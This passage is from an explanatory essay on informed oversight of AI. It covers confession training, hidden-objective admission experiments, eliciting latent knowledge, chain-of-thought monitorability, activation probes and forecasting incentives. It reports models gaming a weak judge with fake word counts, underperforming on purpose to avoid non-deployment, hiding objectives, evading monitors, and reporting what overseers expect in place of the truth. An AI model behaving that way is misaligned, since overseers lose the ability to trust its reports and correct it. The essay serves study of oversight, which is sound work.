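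The report is a copy of this decoder, and the AI decides how much random noise to add to it. An exact copy would let the overseer read everything the AI hid, while a very noisy one would be useless to her. Saunders proposed this experiment but didn't run it. He expected the AI to find a code that it could read but the overseer couldn't. The experiment is appealing because the experimenter can measure both what the AI hid and how much of it the report reveals.

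### Spreading the choice over many outputs

Jessica Taylor tried to solve the problem without a report. Her *Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* starts from the fact that many different outputs may get the top rating, and that an AI free to choose among them may choose a bad one. She therefore adds a reward for entropy, a measure of how widely the AI spreads its choices. In the standard form of such an objective, the AI does best if the probability of each output y is proportional to

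q(y)·exp(B(y)/α),

where q is a reference distribution, such as the outputs a harmless system would produce, and α sets how much variety counts against the rating. Outputs with equal ratings and equal reference probabilities must then be equally likely. If the top-rated essays consist of 990 originals and 10 copies, the AI will choose a copy only 1% of the time it picks from among them, although the overseer can't tell which ones are copies.

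Christiano objected that the bad outputs may outnumber the good ones. A sound plan has to get every step right, whereas a plan with a subtle bug in one step can vary freely in the others. If only 10 of 1,000 top-rated plans are sound, choosing evenly at random among them gives a flawed plan 99% of the time. Taylor agreed that the designer would have to set up the task so that the resulting mix of outputs was good.

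His more basic objection was that the overseer may be unable to measure the variety of the AI's outputs. The overseer might train another model to estimate how likely the AI was to produce each output. But suppose the AI produces only forbidden strings, by applying a one-way function to inputs that begin with 111. The other model can't distinguish these from random strings, so it overestimates the AI's variety as full, and the overseer can't use its estimates to penalise the AI for producing only forbidden strings.

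Taylor suggested that the AI build its output bit by bit and state the probability of each bit before a random draw decides it, which makes the entropy easy to calculate. For outputs that are hard to produce this way, she sketched programs made of reversible steps, so that no randomness could be lost unnoticed. She accepted that the method would fail for one-way functions.

### Confessions

None of the early schemes had much to run on, because no AI of the time could give a useful account of its own work in ordinary language. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a model that could. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, the confession, after its answer. The request arrives in a system message, which normally comes from the developer and not the user, and the confession has three parts:

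- a list of all the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have followed;
- an analysis of whether it followed each one;
- a list of the uncertainties and difficult judgement calls along the way.

Another model scores the confession for completeness, accuracy and coverage of the uncertainties. This score affects only the reward for the confession, so a model that admits to cheating keeps its reward for the answer and earns another for its honesty. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare this to an anonymous tip line where wrongdoers can turn themselves in, collect the reward and keep the proceeds of their crime.

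The judge doesn't need an answer key, so developers can ask for confessions throughout ordinary training, not just in special tests of honesty. The judge also doesn't see the model's chain of thought. Barak, Wu and colleagues said in a comment on their post that showing it to the judge hadn't helped much, and that they wanted a method that would still work if chains of thought became harder to read.

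OpenAI evaluated the model on tests that differed from its training and were designed to make it scheme, cheat, break instructions or invent facts. Averaged over these tests, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those in which it behaved well, so the share of faults that went unreported depends on how often the model misbehaved. For example, it would be one in ten if the model misbehaved in 44% of cases, but four in ten if it misbehaved in 11%.

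According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions came from real confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Confessions also still worked when the model answered without a chain of thought.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to say so and to count the misbehaviour as a failure to follow an instruction, while the untrained model was more often unsure whether it had misbehaved. The confessions clearly became more useful, but it is less clear that the model became more honest. Part of the gain may have come from checking its work more carefully, and although the tests gave the model reasons to misbehave in its answer, they did not necessarily give it reasons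 to lie about it afterwards.

One experiment deliberately used a weak judge. The model had to write texts with a set number of words in each sentence, and the same judge, which was bad at counting, scored both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences whatever their length, and the judge missed more and more of the errors. Meanwhile, the confessions became more accurate, until they admitted nearly all the errors. For example, when the model had to write a letter in the voice of a famous chef, it labelled the first sentence "(12)", then confessed that the sentence did not appear to have 12 words.

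### When admitting a fault doesn't pay

Barak and colleagues explain how a judge too weak to detect cheating could still train a model to confess honestly. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the judge, so it does better by tricking the judge. When it then writes its confession, a lie might again succeed half the time, but an honest confession can point to the exact line of code where it cheated, which the judge can easily verify. Confessing honestly has the higher expected reward whenever the judge is more likely to accept an honest admission than a false denial.

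A comment on the post by Barak and colleagues describes a case where a full confession isn't the AI's best strategy. The AI has tampered with a measurement so subtly that the judge would miss it 99.9% of the time (t), but would understand an honest explanation only 95% of the time (v). Because t is higher than v, the AI does better to confess some small fault and leave out the tampering. On this reasoning, confessions should work well for a copied essay, where naming the source is enough to prove the copying, and badly for faults that are hard to explain even to a willing judge.

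The comment suggests an extra reward that rises with the seriousness of the worst fault that the AI accurately confesses. In Christiano's sum, such a bonus would reward the AI for committing serious faults. Here it wouldn't, because the confession's reward doesn't count towards the answer's reward, but it could still encourage the AI to exaggerate faults that the judge can't check. In reply, one of the OpenAI researchers described plans to give the judge more computing time than the model and to penalise heavily any confession that omits tampering or a judgement call. The judge can penalise only the omissions it finds, so Saunders's problem with rare detection returns for subtle faults.

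Another objection in the comments is that the AI may learn to report what a person would conclude from the visible results instead of what it knows. Both reports earn the same reward when that person would be right, and the judge may well prefer the person's conclusion even when it is wrong. The researcher answered that an AI can't predict its judge perfectly, so telling the truth is safer. That seems reasonable for current systems, but the argument weakens as AIs get better at prediction, and informed oversight is supposed to work for those AIs too.

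One participant proposed training the AI on tasks with planted opportunities to cheat, so that the developers would know what an honest confession should include. The AI might then also report cheating when nobody had planted the opportunity. The objector thought this could work for AIs at roughly human level, but saw a serious risk that a scheming AI would recognise the planted tasks and behave differently on others.

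The OpenAI researcher hoped that truthful confession could become a reflex that even a very capable model couldn't suppress. He thought such a model might still try to get around it by writing things in its own working that would distort the confession, and he admitted that nobody yet knows how to prevent this.

### What the model did and why it did it

On one test, confessions got worse after training. The model was told that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to fail on purpose. In most of the new failures to confess that Barak and colleagues examined, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it did so to stay below the threshold. They regard these as borderline cases.

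The reason for a wrong answer matters a great deal to an overseer, because a deliberate error can look exactly like an honest mistake. A commenter worried that training might make models more open about cheating but less open about other kinds of misalignment. This would be easy to overlook, because cheating gets in the way of making models useful and the other kinds may not. The OpenAI researcher agreed that the result needed more study and that confessions so far are better at revealing what a model did than why it did it.

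The confession's fixed form is a related limit, because a model may honestly answer the questions its developers ask without disclosing problems they didn't think to ask about, as Barak and colleagues acknowledge. They also gave confessions to an AI monitor that had to detect whether hints or biases had influenced a model's answers. In many of these tests, the monitor did worse with confessions than with the chain of thought, though confessions improved its results in some cases.

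### What changed between 2016 and 2025

OpenAI's method closely resembles the shortened formula that Christiano considered, since the answer's reward changes only the answer and the confession's reward changes only the confession. But in Christiano's formula the overseer uses the report to rate the output, while OpenAI's reward for the answer doesn't depend on the confession. The AI therefore can't raise the answer's reward by leaving a fault, such as copying from memory, out of the confession, but admitting the fault doesn't lower that reward either. In the essay example, the AI would submit the copy, get 9, confess, get the full reward for confessing, and do the same next time. OpenAI accepts that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

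Developers can still act on confessions. One comment on the post by Barak and colleagues suggests treating them as bug reports on training tasks and judges that reward cheating. Developers would make the repairs between rounds of training, which would put Saunders's idea of a learning overseer into practice. This would also bring back some of the pressure that the separate rewards removed. If confessions expose 90 of 100 ways to cheat and the developers close all 90, training can reward only the ten that the confessions missed. The model then cheats in fewer ways, but its confessions reveal none of them.

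Both rewards still train the same network, so training the confession could change the answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that stays switched off while the model writes its main answer. This is close to the second model that Christiano considered, but the reporter starts with the first model's weights, so it doesn't have to learn to interpret an unfamiliar network.

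### Learning honesty from small mistakes

Simply asking a model about its behaviour, without any of this training, can work badly. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models had to predict their behaviour from abstract descriptions of situations, and the correlation between their direct self-reports and their actual behaviour was only +0.04. Asking which of two situations was more likely to bring out the behaviour raised the correlation to +0.22, but asking about AI assistants in general gave +0.16, so most of what the models got right probably wasn't about themselves. They also understated how often they would do harm. Predicting behaviour is harder than confessing to it, because a confessing model can look back at what it wrote, but a tendency to deny harm would be a problem for both.

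In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested confessions in a setting where the model did lie before it was trained to confess. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In each one, the model answers a school-level question, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. The model's first answer is wrong in half of the conversations. The training covered both of the model's replies, so the model learned to make mistakes as well as to admit them.

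They then gave the model long tasks, with instructions to pursue a hidden objective and keep it confidential. In one task, it had to book flights for a group of visitors while secretly using only American Airlines, even though this was far more expensive. When questioned afterwards, the untrained model always denied having a hidden objective. The trained model nearly always admitted it, and claimed to have one in at most 1% of the cases where it had none. Under further questioning, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task. In three of the four tasks, giving the model an innocent cover story didn't reduce this share.

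Multiple-choice questions about hidden objectives worked best. Questions about harm worked worst, partly because some of the objectives weren't obviously harmful. Li and colleagues also suspect that earlier training made the model reluctant to call itself harmful. An overseer who asks only whether an output is harmful may therefore miss things that the same AI would admit if the question described them differently.

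In further experiments, the researchers trained the model only to admit mistakes that they had written into the conversation for it. The effect shrank sharply on two tasks, and the model no longer revealed any details. The model seems to have needed practice in admitting errors that it would make itself.

They also tried questions so hard that the model consistently gave the same wrong answer and apparently believed it. Training it to call this answer false, which was correct, removed most of the benefit. Training it to call the answer true, which was honest but incorrect, restored most of it. So the training worked when the admissions matched what the model believed. This is a problem for an overseer, who can often check the facts but can't see what the AI believes. If she rewards correct reports, she rewards the AI for saying something it doesn't believe whenever it is sincerely mistaken.

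The training also made the model less likely to follow a system message that conflicted with a user's request (61% of the time, down from 72%). The order to keep the objective secret was in a system message, so some of the admissions may reflect weaker obedience rather than greater honesty. Li and colleagues think this contributed but was probably not the main cause. As with OpenAI's confessions, the training didn't stop the misbehaviour, and the model completed its hidden objectives about as often as before.

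To leave the working model unchanged, they also had a trained copy answer questions about tasks the original had carried out. The copy detected hidden objectives almost as well but recovered fewer details, and cover stories now misled it.

It may also be possible to get such admissions without a dedicated report. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, compared methods on a varied set of models that lie. The most effective methods included prompting models to be honest and training them on general examples of not deceiving.

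In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the hidden objective was always written in the model's instructions, so the model could confess by repeating what it had read. They caution that the method might not reveal objectives a model picked up during training, since it may pursue those without being able to describe them.

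## How can anyone tell whether a report matches what the AI computed?

One objection to OpenAI's confessions was that an AI may learn to report what a person would conclude instead of what it knows. Christiano, Cotra and Xu had already described this problem and tried to solve it in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center.

### The diamond and the camera

Their example is a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The machinery is too complicated for people, so an AI operates it. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Another part searches for a sequence whose predicted video people would like. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, but the predicted videos look just as good for others that let a thief replace it with a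 fake or put a false picture in front of the camera.

The predictor must represent such tampering somewhere in its internal computation, z, to forecast the video that follows. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses z to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People train the reporter on cases they understand and hope it will also answer honestly in other cases.

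Two very different reporters would do well in this training. A direct translator finds what z represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A human simulator takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would believe.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
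| A thief takes the diamond in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief tapes a photograph over the lens and leaves the tape visible | The diamond, with a strip of tape | No | No |
| A thief feeds the camera a flawless false picture | The diamond | No | Yes |

People can supply reliable answers only for the first three rows, where the reporters agree. If they make mistakes, training will even favour the human simulator. For example, if they mislabel 10 of 1,000 training videos, the human simulator reproduces their mistakes and matches all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 990.

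### Remedies that fell short

Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work however the AI thought. One person proposed a way to train the reporter, and another looked for a conceivable AI for which that training would fail. They rejected a proposal if they found a single plausible failure, even if the proposal might work well in practice.

They first looked for training questions on which the two reporters would disagree. For example, a person could operate the vault herself, try to fool her colleagues, and then supply the true answers. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find, and she exploits one that her colleagues don't think of. A reporter that simulates her colleagues will give the wrong answer. But training might produce a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks for all hundred weaknesses. This reporter would answer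 every training question correctly and still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

AI assistants could teach people the physics first, but Christiano and colleagues object that this might take far more computation than training the predictor did. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less computation than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. They also considered searching for the model of the world that would let people predict the videos best, and having people adopt it. But that model might not contain diamonds or thieves, so people could use it to predict the video without learning whether the diamond was there. Christiano hoped a bridging hypothesis could close this gap.

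If the training questions can't separate the two reporters, developers can try to favour the direct translator by adding a penalty based on how a reporter works. When two reporters answer equally well, training then favours the one with the smaller penalty. A penalty on complexity may favour the translator only if the predictor is small enough, because the translator needs a kind of dictionary that may grow with the predictor, while a human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. Suppose that model takes a million numbers to specify, and the dictionary takes one number for every ten parts of the predictor. For a predictor with a million parts, the dictionary takes 100,000 numbers, so the translator is simpler. For one with a hundred million parts, it takes ten million, so the simulator is simpler.

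A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness, though Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about it because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. They also considered penalising a reporter for relying on results that the predictor computes late. A translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the thief takes the diamond, while a human simulator has to wait for the finished video. But a bad reporter could save time by stopping once it is clear that either the diamond is safe or people will believe it is. If a careful thief tampers with the camera before deciding whether to steal anything, this reporter will say the diamond is safe before the predictor has worked out whether it is stolen.

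Two other penalties rely on comparisons. One is for reporters that would work with many different predictors, since a human simulator needs only the video, while a translator depends on the details of one particular z. A bad reporter could avoid this penalty by memorising its own predictor and giving nonsense answers when attached to any other. That takes little memory if the predictor is large but follows simple rules, like a simulation of physics. The last penalty is for inconsistent answers across similar cases. For example, a reporter might be shown two nearly identical break-ins and report tampering only in the one where the tape is visible. A bad reporter might learn to give consistent answers too, although Christiano and colleagues thought their argument for this was far from conclusive.

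These failures show that none of the methods is guaranteed to work, but they don't show that real training would produce a human simulator. Christiano gave about a 50% chance that some solution could work even in the worst case.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues later proved a related limit in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). In their example, an AI answers questions about the weather using measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Nobody measures sunshine, so the developers can't make the reward depend directly on it, though the AI may be able to infer it. The paper considers training methods that don't distinguish between agents that perform optimally however their environment changes. It proves that such a method may produce an agent that predicts the evaluator's verdict instead of reporting what it believes, even if every verdict during training was correct.

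Feedback on behaviour alone therefore can't guarantee honesty. The theorem doesn't show how likely dishonesty is, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine how the AI reached its answer. But access to z isn't enough. The reporter in the diamond example already reads z, and if people reward it only for its answers, it may learn to use z to simulate those people.

### Reading the chain of thought

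An overseer can read part of z in a model's chain of thought without asking for a report. But much of the computation behind each word stays inside the network, so the text may omit or misdescribe what led to the answer.

A chain of thought is faithful if it states the considerations that produced the answer. Researchers can't compare it with the model's entire computation, so they add a known consideration and test whether the model reports it. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

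Suppose the model switches to the hinted option on 200 of 1,000 questions, but would have switched on 20 of them without a hint because its answers vary. The hint therefore caused about 180 of the switches. If the model's chain of thought reports using the hint in 90 of those, it is faithful about half the time.

This score covers only the kinds of influence that researchers think to plant. They can remove a hint from a question, but not a habit the model acquired in training. Like the tools that list influences on an output, the test would also miss a relevant fact that the model noticed and ignored.

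Monitorability is a more practical standard. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* defines it as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest in an agent's behaviour, such as whether it is deceiving someone. The chain of thought doesn't have to describe the model's reasoning accurately, as long as it reveals the misbehaviour. To measure monitorability, researchers need cases where they know from other evidence what the model did. Suppose a monitor that sees only the model's actions catches 50 of 100 cases of cheating, and one that also reads the chain of thought catches 80, with the same number of false alarms. Access to the chain of thought then lets the monitor catch 30 more cases.

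OpenAI found that models were generally easier to monitor when they thought for longer. A smaller model that thinks for longer can match a larger one that thinks briefly, while being easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation this requires a "monitorability tax". Asking the model follow-up questions and reading its reasoning about them also helped. Reinforcement learning at the scale then in use didn't seem to reduce monitorability much overall, though on some tasks that needed little reasoning, the chain of thought got shorter during training and monitorability fell. OpenAI has since published much of its test suite so that other developers can report the same measurements.

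In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than previous models. The model card, OpenAI's published description of the model and its tests, reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* (2026). At most output lengths, Astra's monitorability was significantly lower than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to a passage quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* (2026), this means that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information when the model misbehaves.

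OpenAI tested Astra both with and without an incentive to evade its monitors. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) concludes that the model could evade them under adversarial conditions, based largely on tests that instructed it to do so. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra hides coded reasoning in innocent-looking text, which it takes as a sign that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Its evaluations also suggest that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

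A model that misbehaves less often can still have more undetected misbehaviour if its monitoring is weaker. Suppose one model misbehaves in 20 of 1,000 tasks and its monitors miss a tenth of those cases, while another misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 and its monitors miss half. The monitors miss two cases from the first model and five from the second.

The model's design may also affect how much reasoning appears as text. News reports say that Astra uses a looped transformer, a network that passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more computation before it writes a word. The experts in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) worried that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people could read none of the reasoning. They were less worried that it made Astra itself harder to monitor.

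### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

Training that penalises what a model writes in its chain of thought can teach it to leave things out of that reasoning without changing what it does. OpenAI therefore avoids penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning, and intends to hide the chain of thought from the graders, the language models that score the model's work. CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis* reproduces an announcement in which OpenAI says it does this to preserve monitorability.

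In the same announcement, OpenAI disclosed that graders had sometimes seen the chain of thought by accident, and that this had affected models it had already released. OpenAI corrected the reward systems involved and found no clear evidence that monitorability had suffered. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. But the exposure was limited, so these findings don't show that a developer could safely let graders read the chain of thought all the time.

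The rule creates a problem for informed oversight when the report is the chain of thought. If the overseer uses the chain of thought to rate the output, she is grading the reasoning, but if she ignores it, she has to rate the output without some of the best information available.

### Reading the network's activations

An overseer can also look at activations, the numbers a network produces internally as it processes an input. A simple probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers can choose the weights so that the total is high for true statements and low for false ones, then apply the probe to new statements.

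*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises earlier results. Azaria and Mitchell showed in 2023 that a model's internal signals can predict whether a claim it generates is true, even when the text is misleading. Burns and colleagues found in 2022 that researchers could recover information about truth without labelling any statements as true or false. These results suggest that a model often has relevant knowledge before it reliably expresses it.

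A probe can recover the truth behind a model's false answer only if the model's activations represent that truth. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) considers a model that can answer as either of two characters, Alice and Bob, one of whom is truthful. The model might represent the truthful character's answer whichever character is speaking, in which case a probe could recover the truth even when the output is false. But if the model represents only the current speaker's answer, a probe can't recover the truth while the untruthful character is speaking.

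The human simulator problem also applies to probes. If people label the training statements, a probe may learn to detect what people believe instead of what is true. Researchers can test for this with popular misconceptions, because they know the correct answers, but not with facts that the AI has learned but people don't know.

A probe tests for something a researcher chose in advance, so it isn't much help in finding a fault that nobody foresaw. Some newer methods turn activations into sentences. A language model normally converts each piece of its input text into a list of numbers. Researchers can replace one of these lists with activations from the AI they are studying, add a question in plain words, and have the language model generate an answer. They train the language model to do this on activations from texts they chose, so they know what the answers should be.

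To check a decoder, researchers can teach an AI a secret word that appears nowhere in its current input, then test whether the decoder can find it in the AI's activations. They should also run the decoder on a copy of the AI that never learned the word, because the decoder might guess the word correctly without this information. If the decoder succeeds only with the first AI, the activations contained the word and the decoder could put it into language. This doesn't show that the AI used the word to reach its answer.

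Such a method would miss knowledge that is hard to put into words, and anything in activations that nobody fed to the decoder. It could also miss a rule that the network has learned but isn't using on the current input. A decoder trained on answers that people could check is also a kind of reporter, so it might learn to describe what a person would expect the AI to be thinking.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026, preprint) shows that if any method that reads a network, such as a probe, gives different readings for two inputs, the network must represent them differently. Matching readings don't prove that the network represents the inputs the same way, because the probe may miss a difference. So a negative result from a plagiarism probe clears an essay only if the probe preserves all the information in the representation it reads.

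### What an honest AI can't report

Mahran also considers an AI that reports honestly on itself. He divides all possible inputs into groups, with two inputs in the same group if the AI can't tell them apart. Mathematicians call such a division a partition. Let P(s) be what the AI perceives when it receives input s. Whatever it reports is some function g of that perception, so

if P(s₁) = P(s₂), then g(P(s₁)) = g(P(s₂)).

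If an AI's computation treats two different inputs as identical, an honest report will be the same for both and can't reveal that they differ. Suppose an AI checks scanned contracts but shrinks each scan first, and at the smaller size a forged signature looks exactly like the genuine one. The AI will give the same report on both contracts. If someone asks it to list its weaknesses, it can't discover this one by comparing the shrunken scans. It would need to learn about the difference from someone who can see it.

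The proof assumes that the AI's response depends only on what it perceives, that it carries no memory from one question to the next, and that any random choices count as part of the input. It also assumes that the AI either can or can't tell two inputs apart, whereas real systems may distinguish them weakly or only some of the time. The result applies to inputs the AI sees separately. If it sees both contracts together, that is a third input, and the result doesn't rule out that the AI will notice a difference.

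Mahran counts copying as perception, which limits what the result implies for language models. A model that can repeat its prompt word for word can tell any two prompts apart, even if it understands neither. Its blind spots are therefore usually failures of understanding, which the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem matters more for systems that lose information when they take in their input, like the contract checker.

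The AI never had the missing information, so the forged signature isn't an omission error. As with harms it can't foresee, the AI can't exploit the overseer's mistake.

An AI that reports strategically may overstate or understate its ability to distinguish the two signatures. An overseer can disprove an overstatement with a suitable test, which the AI will fail. But an AI that has the ability can respond exactly as if it didn't, and then no test of its behaviour alone will prove that it does.

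### Which sources of evidence may last

An overseer can limit what an AI hides by checking its claims against sources it doesn't control. Suppose the AI can write anything it likes in its chain of thought but can't alter the system's log. If it claims to have run 40 tests and the log shows none, the overseer can reject the claim. But the log doesn't record whether the AI weighed the results carefully, so the AI can still mislead the overseer about that. Mahran proves more generally that an AI can use a source it controls to hide only the distinctions that no other source reveals, provided that the overseer checks the sources against each other and the AI doesn't interfere with the others. Asking the AI for another explanation in its chain of thought doesn't add an independent source.

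In *Loss of Oversight* (2026), Jordan Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined how long such sources are likely to remain useful. They interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities, and identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. Their conclusions are expert judgements about the period before AI fully automates AI research, not measurements of a decline.

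They consider the chain of thought the most informative source at present, but say it is under significant pressure. Astra's results, four months later, fit that assessment. UK AISI adds in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026) that the experts disagreed about whether models that reason entirely in their internal state will replace those that reason in text. If they do, overseers will lose one of their strongest sources of evidence.

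Overseers could still watch what a model does. AISI's researchers regard this as a minimum level of oversight that works when harmful actions are obvious but isn't sufficient by itself. Tests of behaviour are becoming less reliable because models increasingly recognise them and adjust what they do. AI systems currently store memories and communicate with one another in text, but future systems might store memories as lists of numbers or keep changing their weights while in use. Either change would make incidents harder to investigate.

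The alternatives aren't ready to fill these gaps. Some developers have started using simple probes in their products, but more advanced ways of reading activations are still experimental. Training models to be open about their behaviour, for example through confessions, is also at an early stage, and the experts disagreed about whether such honesty would carry over from training to real use.

In a personal comment on the research, Jordan Taylor describes current oversight as "pretty decent". He thinks people can usually catch AIs that misbehave deliberately and find hidden goals that a model is aware of having. Problems that the model isn't aware of are generally much harder to catch.

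The institute's researchers recommend that developers keep the most informative and fragile sources out of training, and that these sources be unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the ones used in training. For example, a developer might train a model to confess and use its chain of thought only to check the confessions. If the developer rewarded the model for how both looked, their agreement would be much weaker evidence that either was true.

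## How can an action be judged when nobody can see what would have happened without it?

Logs, confessions and activations record what happened, but an overseer judging an action also needs to know what would have happened otherwise. If an AI that plans treatment at a hospital orders an operation and the patient recovers, the operation deserves credit only if he would have done worse without it. A counterfactual check compares what followed an action with what would have followed if nobody had taken it, but the overseer can observe only the first.

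Repetition solves part of the problem. Drug trials give a treatment to a randomly chosen half of a large group and compare the two halves. Training similarly compares the rewards for different actions over many similar cases. Luck can still distort a single rating, but the AI can't predict that error, so it can't exploit it.

Repetition doesn't help when a decision comes up only once, such as whether to close the hospital, or when the action changes what the overseer sees. Suppose she rates the AI by how much pain patients report. A heavy sedative stops the reports whether or not it treats the cause, so her results are misleading even across a thousand patients, and the AI can predict the error each time.

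### An answer that nobody reads

An AI that only makes forecasts can still influence the results it is scored against. Suppose it forecasts whether the region will run out of an antibiotic next month. Its penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 for a shortage and 0 otherwise. The chance of a shortage is normally 5%, but if hospitals read that one is certain, they stock up and cause it. The average penalty is then 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475 for a forecast of 5%, and zero for a forecast of 100%. Training therefore pushes the AI towards the forecast that causes the shortage.

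Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle removes this incentive. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. In randomly chosen months, say one in 100, software hides the answer from everybody, waits to see what happens, and then scores the answer. In the other months, people read the answer and the AI gets no score. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the principle as a strict separation, in which the supervisor never sees an answer that serves as training feedback.

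Now only the erased forecasts are scored. A forecast of 100% receives an average penalty of 0.95, while a forecast of 5% still receives 0.0475, so the honest forecast has the lowest penalty. The drawbacks are that the hospitals get no forecast in one month out of 100, and the forecasts they do read predict what would happen in a month when nobody read them.

This works because the antibiotic either runs out or doesn't, even if nobody reads the forecast, so an erased forecast can still be right or wrong. But if software erases an order for an operation, nobody operates and there is no result to score. Carrying out the order produces a result, but the action can then again influence the result used to judge it.

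### Forecasts about the option nobody takes

The hospital could instead ask the AI to forecast the outcome of each action, then choose for itself. Suppose a patient can have only one of two operations. Operation A cures half of all patients and operation B cures one in ten. The AI knows this but the hospital doesn't. The hospital asks the AI for each operation's chance of success and performs the one with the higher forecast. It scores the AI by squared error on that forecast alone, because it never learns how the other operation would have turned out.

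An honest forecast of an event with probability q has an expected squared error of q(1 − q). If the AI is honest, the hospital performs A and the AI's expected loss is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the AI claims that A works only 5% of the time, the hospital performs B and the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The AI therefore gets a lower expected loss by understating A's success rate, although this cuts the number of cures from 50 in 100 to 10 in 100.

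The lie is about an operation that nobody performs, so no result will ever contradict it. An overseer who checks the AI's record will find that the events it gave a 10% chance happened 10% of the time, as they should.

Squared error rewards predictable results, whether they are good or bad. An operation that always failed would be better still for the AI, because its expected loss would be zero. If A cured 95% of patients, the AI would have no reason to lie, because A would then be both better and more predictable.

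Yiling Chen, Ian Kash, Mike Ruberry and Victor Shnayder are behind the known remedy. The hospital performs each operation with some probability above zero, however bad its forecast, and divides the squared error by that probability. Write p for a forecast, o for the result (1 or 0) and w for the probability that the hospital performs the operation. The AI's expected loss is

w_A · E[(p_A − o_A)²] / w_A + w_B · E[(p_B − o_B)²] / w_B = E[(p_A − o_A)²] + E[(p_B − o_B)²].

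The probabilities cancel, so the AI gains nothing by steering the choice. Both forecasts count in full, and the AI minimises each term by forecasting honestly. The table assumes the hospital performs the operation with the higher forecast 99% of the time.

| Forecasts for A and B | Usual choice | Loss if only the usual choice counts | Loss with random choice and weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 10% (honest) | A | 0.25 | 0.34 |
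| 5% and 10% (A talked down) | B | 0.09 | 0.54 |

For these operations, the remedy does little harm. One patient in 100 gets B instead of A, which means 0.4 fewer cures per 100 patients on average. But the hospital must sometimes choose each option the AI forecasts, including any that would kill the patient, and no hospital would agree to that.

Making the fatal option extremely unlikely doesn't solve the problem. Even at odds of one in a million, the hospital must be willing to carry out that option if it is drawn. The AI would also receive the penalty too rarely to learn from it, as with Saunders's checks. And if the AI expects the hospital to back out whenever that option is drawn, it expects no penalty for a false forecast about it.

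### Paying for success as well as accuracy

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied scores that avoid randomising, known as decision scoring rules. The AI recommends one operation and forecasts its chance of success, and the hospital always follows the recommendation. One simple rule gives the AI a point for a cure and subtracts the squared error of its forecast. If the operation succeeds with probability q and the AI forecasts p, its expected score is

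q − [q(1 − q) + (p − q)²] = q² − (p − q)².

The AI does best by setting p equal to q, which is honest, and by recommending the operation with the highest q. It gets 0.25 for honestly recommending A and at most 0.01 for recommending B.

The drawback is that the hospital learns nothing about the other operation except that the AI considers it no better. It also can't reward accurate forecasts of anything besides success without distorting the recommendation. Suppose it wants to know whether the patient will go home within a week, and also subtracts the squared error of that forecast from the AI's reward. Half the patients go home within a week of operation A, and none do after operation C, which cures 45%. Recommending A honestly now earns 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, while C earns 0.45² ≈ 0.20, so the AI recommends the worse operation. Even if the hospital gives the extra forecast less weight, the AI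 will still recommend the worse operation when the two are close enough in quality.

The AI now also has a stake in the result. Unlike a forecaster scored only on accuracy, it gets a higher reward whenever the hospital records a cure, even if the record is wrong.

### Asking about a different action

Uesato and colleagues assume that an AI can influence every channel through which it gets feedback, including any record of results. They replace results with approval, which is a supervisor's judgement of how good an action is, including its long-term consequences. Since this judgement already covers the future, training rewards each step only by the approval for that step.

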